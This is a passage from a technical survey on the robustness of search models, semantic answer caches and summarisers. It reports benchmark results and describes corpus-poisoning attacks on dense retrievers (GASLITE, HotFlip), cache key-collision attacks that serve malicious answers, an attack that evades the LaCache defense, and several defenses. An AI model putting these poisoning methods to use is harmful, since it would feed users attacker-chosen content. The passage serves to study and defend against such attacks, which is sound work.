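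Synonym substitution lowered every model's retrieval performance on MS MARCO, by 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions average 17.6 words. MS MARCO queries average six words, so changing one word alters a much larger share of the query.

Some of this loss comes from alterations that make a query unnatural or change its meaning. Nobody would ask when a phone is "arriving out". King is a character in the Tekken video games, so asking about "the King of Tekken" slightly changes the question. The typo results are easier to trust because a misspelled word usually leaves the user's intention clear.

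### Negation

*NevIR* (2023) tests whether a search model handles negation correctly. Each item has two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, and two queries, each of which matches one passage. As with a contrast set, the model passes an item only if it gets both queries right, by ranking the matching passage higher for each. A score well below the 25% expected from random ranking suggests that the model mostly ranks the same passage first for both queries, regardless of the negation.

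In 2023, cross-encoders scored slightly above chance and every other design scored below it. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) confirmed these results and tested newer models. The table shows some of their scores on the 1,380 test pairs.

| Model | Design | Both queries right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | keyword matching | 2.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | embedding | 8.1 |
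| text-embedding-3-large | embedding | 22.6 |
| GritLM-7B | embedding | 39.0 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | cross-encoder | 43.5 |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | prompted LLM | 70.1 |
| o3-mini | prompted LLM | 77.3 |

People score 100%. The LLMs in the table date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

Training on NevIR improves scores on that benchmark but can badly harm ordinary search. One embedding model rose from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR, but its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was only 0.06 by the end of training. (Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document.) When van den Elsen and colleagues instead chose the point in training with the best average of the two scores, the model scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The training also did not help embedding models with queries that exclude something, such as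 a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

*NSFL* (2026) avoids retraining. It scores a document d against a negated query by combining two similarities:

new score = 2 × sim(negated query, d) − sim(plain query, d)

This increases the effect of whatever the negation changed, and the share of pairs with both queries right rose by 19% to 25% as a result. But a user types only one query, so a search system would have to create the plain version itself.

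A model can also order the two passages correctly but rank them too low to be useful, for instance 100th and 101st. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested NevIR queries on a collection of 2,081 passages. The combined results of BM25 and two neural retrievers had the passages in the correct order for both queries in 10.8% of 1,363 pairs. Rescoring the top 20 passages raised this to 43.4% with bge-reranker-v2-m3 and to 59.0% with the LLM Qwen3-14B. Both rerankers also moved the right passage closer to the top.

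Another ranker, which Bian and colleagues trained only on pairs, preferred the right passage for 56.6% of queries, compared with 52.3% for the combined retrievers. But it also lowered that passage's average rank from 4 to 92. Testing only the order within pairs, without checking the passage's overall position, would therefore have favored the worse system.

Qwen3-14B's result depended partly on the original retrieval scores. The model graded passages from 0 to 4, and for 27% of queries it gave both passages the same grade, so the retrieval scores broke the tie. These ties account for 61% of the remaining errors. The figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Bian and colleagues counted only pairs that the first search had found.

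### Instructions and distracting documents

Many embedding models accept an instruction with the query, such as a request to retrieve the answer to a question. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions on eight models. Irrelevant instructions often scored as well as relevant ones. On a set of science questions, a random string of letters was among the best instructions for Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models tested.

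An ordinary test can miss this problem because its collection contains only possible answers. Myntti and colleagues therefore added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. A model that follows the instruction should rank the answer above the paraphrase. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, adding the paraphrases reduced Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's Recall@1, the share of queries whose correct document ranks first, from 72.4% to 1.4%. Recall@5 fell only from 91.8% to 77.8%, so the answer was usually still in the top five, just below the paraphrase.

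Adding unrelated questions lowered Recall@1 only to 68.5%, so the number of added texts was not the main cause of the drop. Fine-tuning the model on examples in which the paraphrase counts as a wrong result raised Recall@1 from 1.4% to 47.0%, and the fine-tuned model scored 70.6% on the ordinary collection. Whether retrieving the paraphrase is a fault depends on the task. A duplicate-question detector should find it, but a help system that searches questions and answers together should not return the user's own question.

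*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests retrieval from collections that contain conflicting documents. The researchers used an LLM to edit documents so that they denied facts in the originals, then added the edited versions to six collections. Subtopic recall, the share of relevant facts that the top 20 documents cover, fell by 0.07 to 0.25 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and by 0.05 to 0.23 for BM25. Part of this fall is automatic, because the test added the negated facts to the list of facts to cover but still counted only the top 20 documents.

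### Why one document can match many queries

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a searchable collection so that they appear in search results where they don't belong. The attacker does not need to change the model or the users' queries. The attack works because a document can be close to several queries that are not very close to each other. For example, two queries whose embeddings are 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A document midway between them is 30 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is 0.87.

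The same holds for larger groups. Suppose the embeddings q₁, …, qₘ of m queries and the embedding p of a document all have length 1. The document's average similarity to the queries is

(q₁ · p + … + qₘ · p) / m = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the average of the query embeddings. This is highest when p points in the same direction as q̄, and the maximum is the length of q̄. For a large group, that length is about √c, where c is the average cosine similarity between two of the queries. If c is 0.5, one document can reach an average similarity of 0.71. If the queries are more varied and c is 0.1, the limit is 0.32. An attacker can therefore capture questions about one public figure much more easily than questions about everything.

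This limit applies to an ideal embedding, and an attacker still has to find a text whose embedding comes close to it. The planted document must also outscore the genuine documents, so a high average similarity does not guarantee that it will appear in the results.

Some models score documents by the dot product without normalizing vector length, so a document with an unusually long vector can score highly with any query whose vector points even roughly the same way. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found this pattern in Contriever, where planted documents had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary ones. For Dragon+, which was much harder to attack, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65.

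### Three measures of a poisoning attack

Success at rank k is the share of queries for which at least one planted document appears in the top k results. Papers call it appeared@k or top-k attack success rate. The right k depends on the system, for example ten for a page of search results or three for a chatbot that uses only the top three passages.

Change in rank is a suitable measure for attacks that edit a document already in the collection. If the edit moves the document from 400th to 8th, it has gained 392 places. A newly planted document has no earlier rank, so a tester can instead compare its rank with that of an unoptimized document with the same message, or measure how far the genuine documents fall.

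The number of planted documents measures how much effort the attack takes. Papers often give it as a percentage of the collection, which can mislead because 0.01% is about one document in ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments, but 884 in MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages.

### GASLITE

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents GASLITE, an attack that takes a message the attacker wants people to see and adds text optimized to bring the whole document close to the targeted queries. The attacker has white-box access to the embedding model but cannot alter it or see the document collection. These assumptions are realistic for the many systems that use publicly available models.

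Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine models on MS MARCO and varied what the attacker knew about the queries.

| Attacker's knowledge | Documents planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | first place for every test query, in all nine models |
| The topic, with sample queries | 10 | top ten for more than half of new queries on the topic, in six of nine models |
| A broad sample of queries | 100 | top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries, in most models |

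In the single-query test, the message alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query to the message put it in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model. Similarly, Myntti and colleagues found that a copy of the question outranked the answer.

The models varied widely in how vulnerable they were. With Contriever, a single planted document reached the top ten for every new query on a topic. Earlier studies often used Contriever, so their results probably made embedding models in general look more vulnerable than they are. Ben-Tov and Sharif link high vulnerability to dot-product scoring and to models that give even unrelated texts high similarity scores, but they leave open whether either causes it.

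Another attack targeted a chat application that searched the seven Harry Potter books before answering. The attackers planted ten passages, which they had optimized earlier using MS MARCO queries. Planted passages appeared in the top three results for 65% of 20 questions about the main character, and the chatbot's answers turned negative for 35% of the questions. When the passages contained only the attackers' message, without the optimized text, the figures were 5% and zero.

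Filters for unnatural text or unusually long vectors caught most standard GASLITE passages. The attack kept most of its success when it also optimized for natural text. Avoiding the vector-length filter was harder, and success on the model tested fell to 9.6% of queries.

### Reproducing the HotFlip attack

HotFlip is an older method that repeatedly replaces tokens using the model's gradients. Zhong and colleagues applied it to corpus poisoning in 2023, and Li and colleagues repeated their experiments. The attacker again has full access to the model, as well as the dataset's training queries. The table shows how often a planted document reached the top 20 for new queries on Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of questions with answers in Wikipedia.

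| Model | 10 documents: original | 10 documents: reproduced | 50 documents: original | 50 documents: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 52.5 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| ANCE | 14.7 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR, several training sets | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 3.8 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

Most of the results were reproducible. The largest discrepancy was for the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, where the success rate with a single planted document was 0.5% in the original paper and 48.4% in the reproduction. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original.

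They then removed some of the attacker's knowledge. Documents optimized against one model almost never worked on another, with most success rates at 0.0%. For some models, the attack depended less on knowing the queries than on knowing the model. When the attack used documents from the collection in place of queries, adding planted documents equal to 0.01% of the collection still put one in the top 20 for over 80% of queries with both versions of Contriever, on two small datasets. This attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+.

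### How LLM-based models compare

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* uses the same HotFlip attack on its eight models. It treats resistance to planted documents and to query variations as two parts of stability. It also measures generalizability, or how well a model searches across different kinds of tasks, queries and collections. The generalizability tests add BM25 to the comparison and use 30 datasets from the MS MARCO, BEIR, BRIGHT and BrowseComp-Plus benchmarks.

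A plain average over 30 datasets would partly reflect how hard each one is. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall level + model + task type + interaction of model and task type + dataset difficulty + query difficulty + error

They used this to estimate how each embedding model would score on a dataset of average difficulty, and fitted similar models for query type and document source. The table gives the estimated NDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 11 task types, and the success of 50 planted documents at rank 20.

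| Model | Estimated search quality | Attack success, NQ | Attack success, MS MARCO | Attack success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 36.9 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 38.3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 49.1 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 47.9 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 48.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 41.3 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 42.5 | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 38.6 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

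The general-purpose LLM-based models generalized best, and BM25 scored 30.4. Training for reasoning helped on BRIGHT, where ReasonEmbed averaged 37.9 and Qwen3 22.7, but it hurt performance at finding duplicate Quora questions. On that task, ReasonEmbed scored 48.5, compared with 89.0 for Qwen3 and 76.9 for BM25. The paper calls this loss a "specialization tax".

Some of the estimates exaggerate that tax. ReasonEmbed's estimated score on online-community collections is 4.5, but its actual scores on the nine datasets of this type range from 35.5 to 56.4. Quora supplies about 88% of the queries in these datasets and is easy for the other models, so the adjustment for difficulty probably subtracts too much. The estimate of 0.2 for how-to questions, which the paper describes as near-complete failure, may be too low for the same reason.

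GTE's perfect result against planted documents also calls for caution because it comes from only one kind of search. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of single-query attacks, a HotFlip-based attack on one model, GTR-T5, reached the top ten for 27% of queries, while GASLITE did so for 100%. Testing GTE with a stronger attack would be more informative than the zeros in the table.

Planted documents transferred from one of the eight models to another succeeded for less than 1% of queries in every case. This is reassuring for a system whose model is secret. An attacker could still train an imitation of the model and attack that, but the study did not test this approach.

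### Where larger models help

Within the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter version lost 17.4% of its score on NQ when queries contained a typo, and the 8-billion version lost 10.1%. On HotpotQA, planted documents succeeded 25.1% of the time against the smaller version and 11.0% against the larger. Increasing model size helped less, and less consistently, with paraphrasing and reordering. On NQ, planted documents succeeded slightly less often against the 4-billion version than against the 8-billion one.

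Across model families, size was a poor predictor of resistance to planted documents. Linq has 7 billion parameters, yet planted documents succeeded on 43.8% of its HotpotQA queries, far more than for the smallest Qwen3 model.

The average similarity between random documents in a model's embedding space was a better warning sign. On NQ, it had a correlation of 0.92 with the performance loss from typos, though across only seven models. To test whether high similarity makes models less robust, the researchers retrained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out. Average similarity on one dataset fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and ordinary search quality stayed the same, but the model did not become consistently more robust to varied queries.

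Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, tried to predict robustness from size. They trained BERT models with between 0.5 million and more than 80 million parameters, using 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs. Their attack replaced words with synonyms in documents ranked between 100th and 1,000th to move them up. For each set of results, they tried to fit a curve of the form

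loss = (M / size)^μ + δ

where M, μ and δ are constants and δ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. They fitted a similar curve for the amount of training data.

For ordinarily trained models, robustness to the attack generally improved with size but fluctuated too much to fit a curve. After adversarial training, robustness was higher at every size and the curves fitted well, with an R² of 0.908 for model size and 0.995 for amount of data (1 is a perfect fit). The 0.995 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curve has three adjustable constants and there were only five amounts of data.

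Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the amount of data, while ordinary search quality depends more on model size. Their curves for unfamiliar datasets support this, but their curves for adversarial attacks do not. According to the fitted exponents, doubling the data would remove 43% of the reducible loss under attack and 45% on ordinary queries, while doubling the model size would remove 55% under attack and 45% on ordinary queries. The models they tested are about a hundred times smaller than today's 8-billion-parameter models, so the curves may not hold at that size.

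### How an average hides an attack

Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries with one relevant document each, and an attacker targets only the query "Is this heater safe?" The attacker plants ten adverts, which become the top ten results for that query.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | Safety recall notice (relevant) | Planted advert |
| Rank 2 | Product review | Planted advert |
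| Ranks 3 to 10 | Other pages about the heater | Planted adverts |
| Rank 11 | Shop listing | Safety recall notice (relevant) |
| NDCG@10 for this query | 1 | 0 |
| Mean NDCG@10 for all 1,000 queries | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| Success at rank 10, all queries | 0% | 0.1% |
| Success at rank 10, targeted query | 0% | 100% |

The attacker has fully captured the query, but mean NDCG@10 has fallen by only 0.001. If individual query scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error on the mean is about 0.025, 25 times the change. The attack is almost as hard to detect from the attack success rate averaged over all queries.

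NDCG can miss an attack even on the targeted query. If the recall notice stays first and an advert takes second place, NDCG@10 is still 1, but a chatbot that reads the top three results will also read the advert. SAGE's retrieval score can have the opposite problem, because harmless copies of a document may lower it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it among 8.8 million others. The share of held-out phone queries with the brand in the top ten results rose from zero to 76.2%. The iPhone's share fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%, and the Galaxy's stayed the same, so a tester who tracked only the established brands would have noticed almost no change.

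## Answer caches that rely on similarity

A semantic cache stores users' questions to an LLM along with the LLM's answers. When a new question arrives, the cache embeds it and finds the stored question with the highest cosine similarity. If that similarity reaches a set threshold, the user gets the stored answer (a hit). Otherwise the LLM answers the question (a miss), and the cache stores the new question and answer. Each hit saves the cost and delay of an LLM call. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both support such caches.

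A semantic cache is a paraphrase identification model in live use. A false negative causes one unnecessary LLM call, while a false positive gives the user the answer to a different question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) points out that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" can score as highly similar but need different answers. In an account on the technology site InfoQ, a bank customer who no longer wanted a card got instructions for closing an investment account, with a reported confidence of 88.7%.

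Questions built on one template are especially risky. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts that had the same structure but asked about different items. Every hit from GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, was wrong.

### How errors grow with the cache

A cache compares each new question with every stored one, so even a tiny false-positive rate per comparison adds up. Suppose 30% of new questions have a true paraphrase in the cache and the cache always finds it. For the other 70%, suppose each comparison independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. With N stored questions, the chance that one of these new questions gets at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N.

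| Stored questions | Chance of a false match | Wrong answers, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 44.2% | 59.6% |

A cache with a million stored questions would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 100 million per comparison to keep the chance of a false match at 1%.

Real comparisons are not independent. Questions on a popular topic have many near neighbors and unusual ones have few, so errors concentrate in crowded topics and the total grows more slowly than in the table. The total does still grow, however. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026) reports that retrieval gets worse as the stored pool grows, because similar items from different topics crowd the embedding space.

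Xin and Abouelseoud measured errors on two public benchmarks with no attacker involved. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11.4% of chat requests and 34.3% of web searches. At 0.97, both error rates were about 5%, but the share of searches that the cache answered fell from 85.6% to 28.1%. These rates overstate the errors because the benchmarks' labels are too strict. After a blinded human check, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that about 80% of the matches labeled wrong between 0.97 and 0.99 were reusable.

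A strict threshold does not guarantee a low error rate on new traffic either. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches on five streams of queries, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of all queries that may get a wrong answer. Fixed thresholds of 0.97 to 0.99 stayed within the limit in only nine or ten of the 15 cases, and in the worst case the error rate was ten times the limit. They used some of the same benchmarks as Xin and Abouelseoud, so label errors may explain part of the excess. vCache, which learns a separate rule for each stored question, stayed within the limit in 14 cases. But it can't reuse an answer until it has collected several labels for that question, so it sent many repeat questions to the LLM.

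### The key-collision argument

An attacker can also cause false matches on purpose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that semantic caches are inherently open to this. They treat the embedding as a cache key, the value that a system uses to look up a stored entry. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A semantic cache saves work only if different wordings of a question lead to the same entry, so its keys must stay close when the text changes slightly.
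2. A secure key must resist collisions, meaning that nobody should be able to find a different text with a matching key. Cryptographic hash functions achieve this partly through the avalanche effect, in which a tiny change to the input changes the output completely.
3. No key can both stay close and change completely after the same small edit.
4. A semantic cache therefore gives up collision resistance in exchange for hits.

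The third premise is true, but the conclusion needs further support. If a function reduced every text to an exact code for its meaning and then applied a cryptographic hash to that code, rewordings would share a key, and texts with different meanings would have unrelated keys. Collision resistance therefore conflicts with keys that vary smoothly with the text, but not with matching paraphrases as such. In practice, though, building such a function would require solving paraphrase identification perfectly.

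The paper also gives a lower bound on false hits. For one stored answer,

P(answer is wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − P(answer fits the query) / P(hit)

A cache entry's correct hits can't outnumber the queries that its answer fits. If the answer fits 2% of queries but the entry matches 5%, at least 60% of the hits are wrong.

The bound requires no assumptions about embeddings, smoothness or attackers, so it holds for any matching rule and cannot establish the conflict in the argument above. It is informative only when an entry matches more queries than its answer fits. If the entry in the example matched 1% of queries, the bound would be −1, which rules nothing out. For a malicious answer that fits no query, the bound is 1, which means that every hit on it is wrong. How often an attacker can cause such hits has to be measured.

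### Measured attacks

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, an attacker takes a malicious request and searches for extra words that bring its embedding close to that of an ordinary question. A cache shared by many users then stores the LLM's answer to the request and returns it to the next person who asks the ordinary question.

GPTCache matched more than four fifths of the targeted questions to the planted entry, and Amazon's and Microsoft's services did so at roughly the same rate. Cache attacks optimized against one embedding model worked on another about 50% to 87% of the time, but planted search documents almost never transferred between models. This is probably because a cache attack only has to pass a fixed similarity threshold for one known question, while a planted document has to outrank genuine ones. The main tests used a threshold of 0.8 and only 50 ordinary questions. The success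 rate fell gradually as the threshold rose to 0.9.

Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks on other users. It also prevents users from sharing answers, and that sharing produces much of the saving.

### LaCache and the paired metrics

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that checks answers as well as questions. An attacker can word the planted question freely but has much less control over the LLM's answer to it. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough to the new ones.

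Liang and colleagues evaluate defenses with two metrics:

- Attack hit rate is the share of planted questions that the target question still matches. It counts only planted questions for which the LLM gave the malicious answer.
- Benign hit rate is the share of ordinary paraphrase pairs that still match.

Researchers evaluating a defense must report both the attack hit rate and the benign hit rate, because a cache can bring the first to zero by never reusing an answer and the second to 100% by always reusing one. The table shows both rates for the key-collision attack and for two attacks that add text to the target question, one using an instruction and the other false background text.

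| Defense | Attack hits: key collision | Attack hits: added instruction | Attack hits: false background | Benign hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 65% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| LLM judge | 1% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

LaCache gives up seven points of benign hits for a large gain in security. With a smaller embedding model, it gave up about ten.

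Even together, the two metrics don't measure ordinary mistakes. The benign pairs are all paraphrases, so a cache that confuses pausing a subscription with canceling it could still score perfectly on both. A tester should also measure how often the cache gives the same answer to similar questions that need different ones.

LaCache comes with a proof that it detects attacks with high probability. The proof's main assumptions are that the malicious answer differs substantially from the true one and that the difference shows in the first tokens. Liang and colleagues tested an attack that breaks the second assumption by asking the LLM to give the correct answer first and the malicious content afterwards. The attack succeeded end to end in 17.0% of attempts. In most of those cases, the user would see the true answer first, followed by malicious text that often contradicted it.

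### Similarity and the validity of reuse

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the first assumption, because an answer with a wrong date or name can otherwise read like the correct one. It defines a hit as valid only if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. The similarity score compares only the two questions, so it cannot detect an error in the stored answer. If the cache has wrongly stored "the Matterhorn" as the tallest mountain in the Alps, a user who asks the identical question gets an invalid answer even though the cosine similarity is 1.

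*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) uses a related test for ordinary hits, asking an LLM judge whether a correct and complete answer to the old question would also fully answer the new one. The test doesn't check whether the stored answer is correct, so it would miss the Matterhorn error.

Because some invalid hits score higher than valid ones, Zhang, Yao and colleagues go back to the text of the stored question. In the attacks they study, a planted question combines a rewording of the target with extra text that steers the answer. Their defense deletes parts of the stored question and measures

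deletion gain = highest similarity after a deletion − similarity of the full question

In one example, the new question asks for Samuel Blackwell's death date, and the question planted in the cache is "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" Their similarity is 0.974, and deleting "1945?" raises it to 0.996. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" can also raise the similarity, so the cache also checks for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer. Here the answer repeats "1945", so the cache rejects the hit.

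The next table compares defenses, each set to reject about 5% of valid hits (a benign hit rate of about 95%). "Blocked" is the share of planted entries that the defense rejects, and "success" is the share of attacks that would deliver a malicious answer. The subtle attack is new and uses short, fluent questions that hint at a wrong fact.

| Defense | Subtle attack: blocked | Subtle attack: success | Appended wrong answer: blocked | Appended wrong answer: success | Added time per hit |
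|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 80.2% | none |
| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 48.6% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 5.6% | 36.8% | 44.9% | 109 ms |
| LLM judge | 72.3% | 6.4% | 69.5% | 23.6% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion gain and answer check | 82.0% | 0.6% | 95.6% | 2.6% | 0.02 ms |

LaCache does much worse here than in its own tests, but the block rate exaggerates its weakness. Most of the subtle questions did not make the LLM give the wrong answer, so LaCache had nothing to block. Attack hit rate avoids this problem by counting only the planted questions that worked, and LaCache cut successful subtle attacks from 30.0% to 5.6%. It is weak against appended wrong answers, however, where 44.9% of attacks still succeeded.

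The deletion defense also remained fairly effective when attackers adapted to it. When one attacker knew the victim's exact question and optimized directly against the defense, the attack's success rate fell from 58.7% without the defense to 8.7% with it. The defense depends on having access to all the text that the attacker supplied. If a cache uses only the last message of a conversation as its key, an attacker can put the steering text in an earlier message.

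### Offline scores and deployed behavior

Developers usually choose a model for a cache by its score on labeled pairs. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev et al., 2026) tested how well this offline score predicts performance in a simulated cache. The offline score is the area under the precision-recall curve, computed on one labeled candidate per query. In the simulation, an embedding model retrieves 50 candidates, and the cache returns the top one if its score passes the threshold. Cache performance is the area under a curve that plots the share of hits that are correct against the share of queries that get a hit.

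| Model | Type | Offline area | Cache area |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangCache-Embed-v3 | embedding | 0.833 | 0.445 |
| E5-base-v2 | embedding | 0.632 | 0.358 |
| LangCache-Reranker-v1-BCE | reranker | 0.816 | 0.290 |
| LangCache-Reranker-v2-BCE | reranker | 0.748 | 0.171 |
| ColBERTv2.0 | reranker | 0.515 | 0.403 |

Among the ten rerankers, ColBERTv2.0 had the lowest offline score and the highest cache score. The two rerankers trained to label each pair yes or no did well offline but had the lowest cache scores. Among the nine embedding models, the one with the highest offline score also had the highest cache score, and no reranker improved on it.

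Part of the drop is unavoidable because only 45% of the test queries have a match. Once the cache answers more than 45% of queries, the extra answers must be wrong. Even a perfect model can score at most p(1 − ln p), where p is the share of queries with a match. That limit is 0.81 here, and it would be 0.33 if only 10% of queries had a match.

Much of the rest probably comes from the number of comparisons, as in the base-rate example. A model can score the labeled candidate sensibly and still score one of the other 49 higher. ColBERTv2.0's scores were normalized across the 50 candidates, so a high score meant that a candidate stood out from the others. Without normalization, its cache area fell from 0.403 to 0.020. Adding normalization to other rerankers recovered much of their loss.

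The cache areas are probably somewhat too low because the simulation counts a hit as correct only if it returns the one labeled match, even when another stored question would have worked just as well.

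## Summarisation systems and the metrics that score them

A tester can alter the document a summarizer reads to test the summarizer, or alter the summary it writes to test the metric that scores it. If a change to the document is harmless, such as a typo, the new summary should mean the same as the old one. If a change to the summary makes it false, its score should fall, at least on a faithfulness metric, which checks whether the source supports everything in the summary.

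The two tests are easy to mix up, because testers usually rely on a metric to decide whether the summarizer failed.

### Harmless changes to the source

Testers mostly add typos, substitute synonyms, reorder passages or insert sentences. Reordering is safe only when the order doesn't affect the meaning, so a tester can shuffle ten hotel reviews but not the events of a story. An inserted sentence has to be unimportant enough that a good summary would leave it out.

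The usual score is ROUGE, which compares a system's summary with a reference summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Papers often report these as F1 scores multiplied by 100.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, used ROUGE to measure the damage from SummAttacker, a white-box attack with three steps:

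1. Find the source word with the highest attention weight while the model writes its summary, skipping the names of people and places.
2. Get ten words from a language model that would fit in its place, leaving out known antonyms.
3. Pick the one that, according to the summarizer's gradients, should most reduce the probability of the correct summary.

Changing a single word lowered one summarizer's ROUGE-1 by 4.01 points on Gigaword, a set of short news texts. Changing 5% of the words in longer CNN/DailyMail articles lowered another summarizer's average ROUGE by 7.33 points. Both summarizers predate today's LLMs, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

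Two of the published examples show how little a fall in ROUGE reveals about errors.

| Word changed in the source | Summary before | Summary after | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spokesman" to "spokesperson" | "philippine president may need heart surgery" | "ramos may need heart surgery" | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| "wildfire" to "bonfire" | "hundreds more homes evacuated as wildfire threatens ski resort" | the same homes evacuated "as winds push bonfire closer to california ski resort" | 0.52 | 0.44 |

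The first summary lost about 26 points even though it is still true, since Fidel Ramos was the Philippine president. The second lost only 8 points, although it placed an Idaho ski resort in California.

The second edit is also unfair, because a bonfire is not a wildfire. The summarizer correctly repeated the word, though it wrongly added California. Chen and colleagues checked their edits with human ratings and the Universal Sentence Encoder. The encoder gave the original and altered Gigaword texts an average similarity of 0.96, but it also gave 0.93 to a pair in which sitting men became standing women.

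### LLM summarizers

LLMs seem much less sensitive to small edits, at least by these scores. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) had GPT-4o write patent abstracts from the claims. ROUGE was 0.30 with clean claims, 0.28 with typos or swapped words, and 0.26 with substituted words, while a BERT-based similarity score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. The paper concludes that the edits do not affect the writing. That may be right, but one wrong dosage in an abstract would barely have changed either score.

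Results on tasks other than summarisation are less reassuring. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests general tasks, reports that word-level changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt open models. Paraphrased prompts did little harm and sometimes helped the open models.

A tester also needs to know how much summaries of the same unaltered document differ. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) criticizes evaluations that score only one summary per document, because LLM summaries can vary considerably. The simplest remedy is to summarize the unaltered document several times and count an edit as harmful only if it changes the summary's content more than rerunning the model does.

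#### Position effects

A fact's position in the source can affect whether it appears in the summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared LLM summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their sources. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Similarity to the beginning exceeded similarity to the middle by at least 5% in 5.4% to 7.6% of Amazon review summaries and in 4.0% to 6.1% of summaries from a media dataset.

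These differences are small, and some may be appropriate because writers often put the main point first. To separate the model's position bias from the writer's ordering, a tester would have to put the same passage in different positions. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) raises this issue for summaries of several documents, where the order is often arbitrary and favouring the first one can skew the summary.

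The effect is clearer when a model has to find evidence in a long source. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), every base model tested neglected evidence in the middle of the source. Training on documents with shuffled sections could reduce the bias, but it produced worse citations and evidence than ordinary training.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that faithfulness tends to fall towards the end of long summaries, in tests that included Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Source length made little difference. A tester who checks only the opening sentences of a long summary will probably underestimate its error rate.

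#### Instructions hidden in the source

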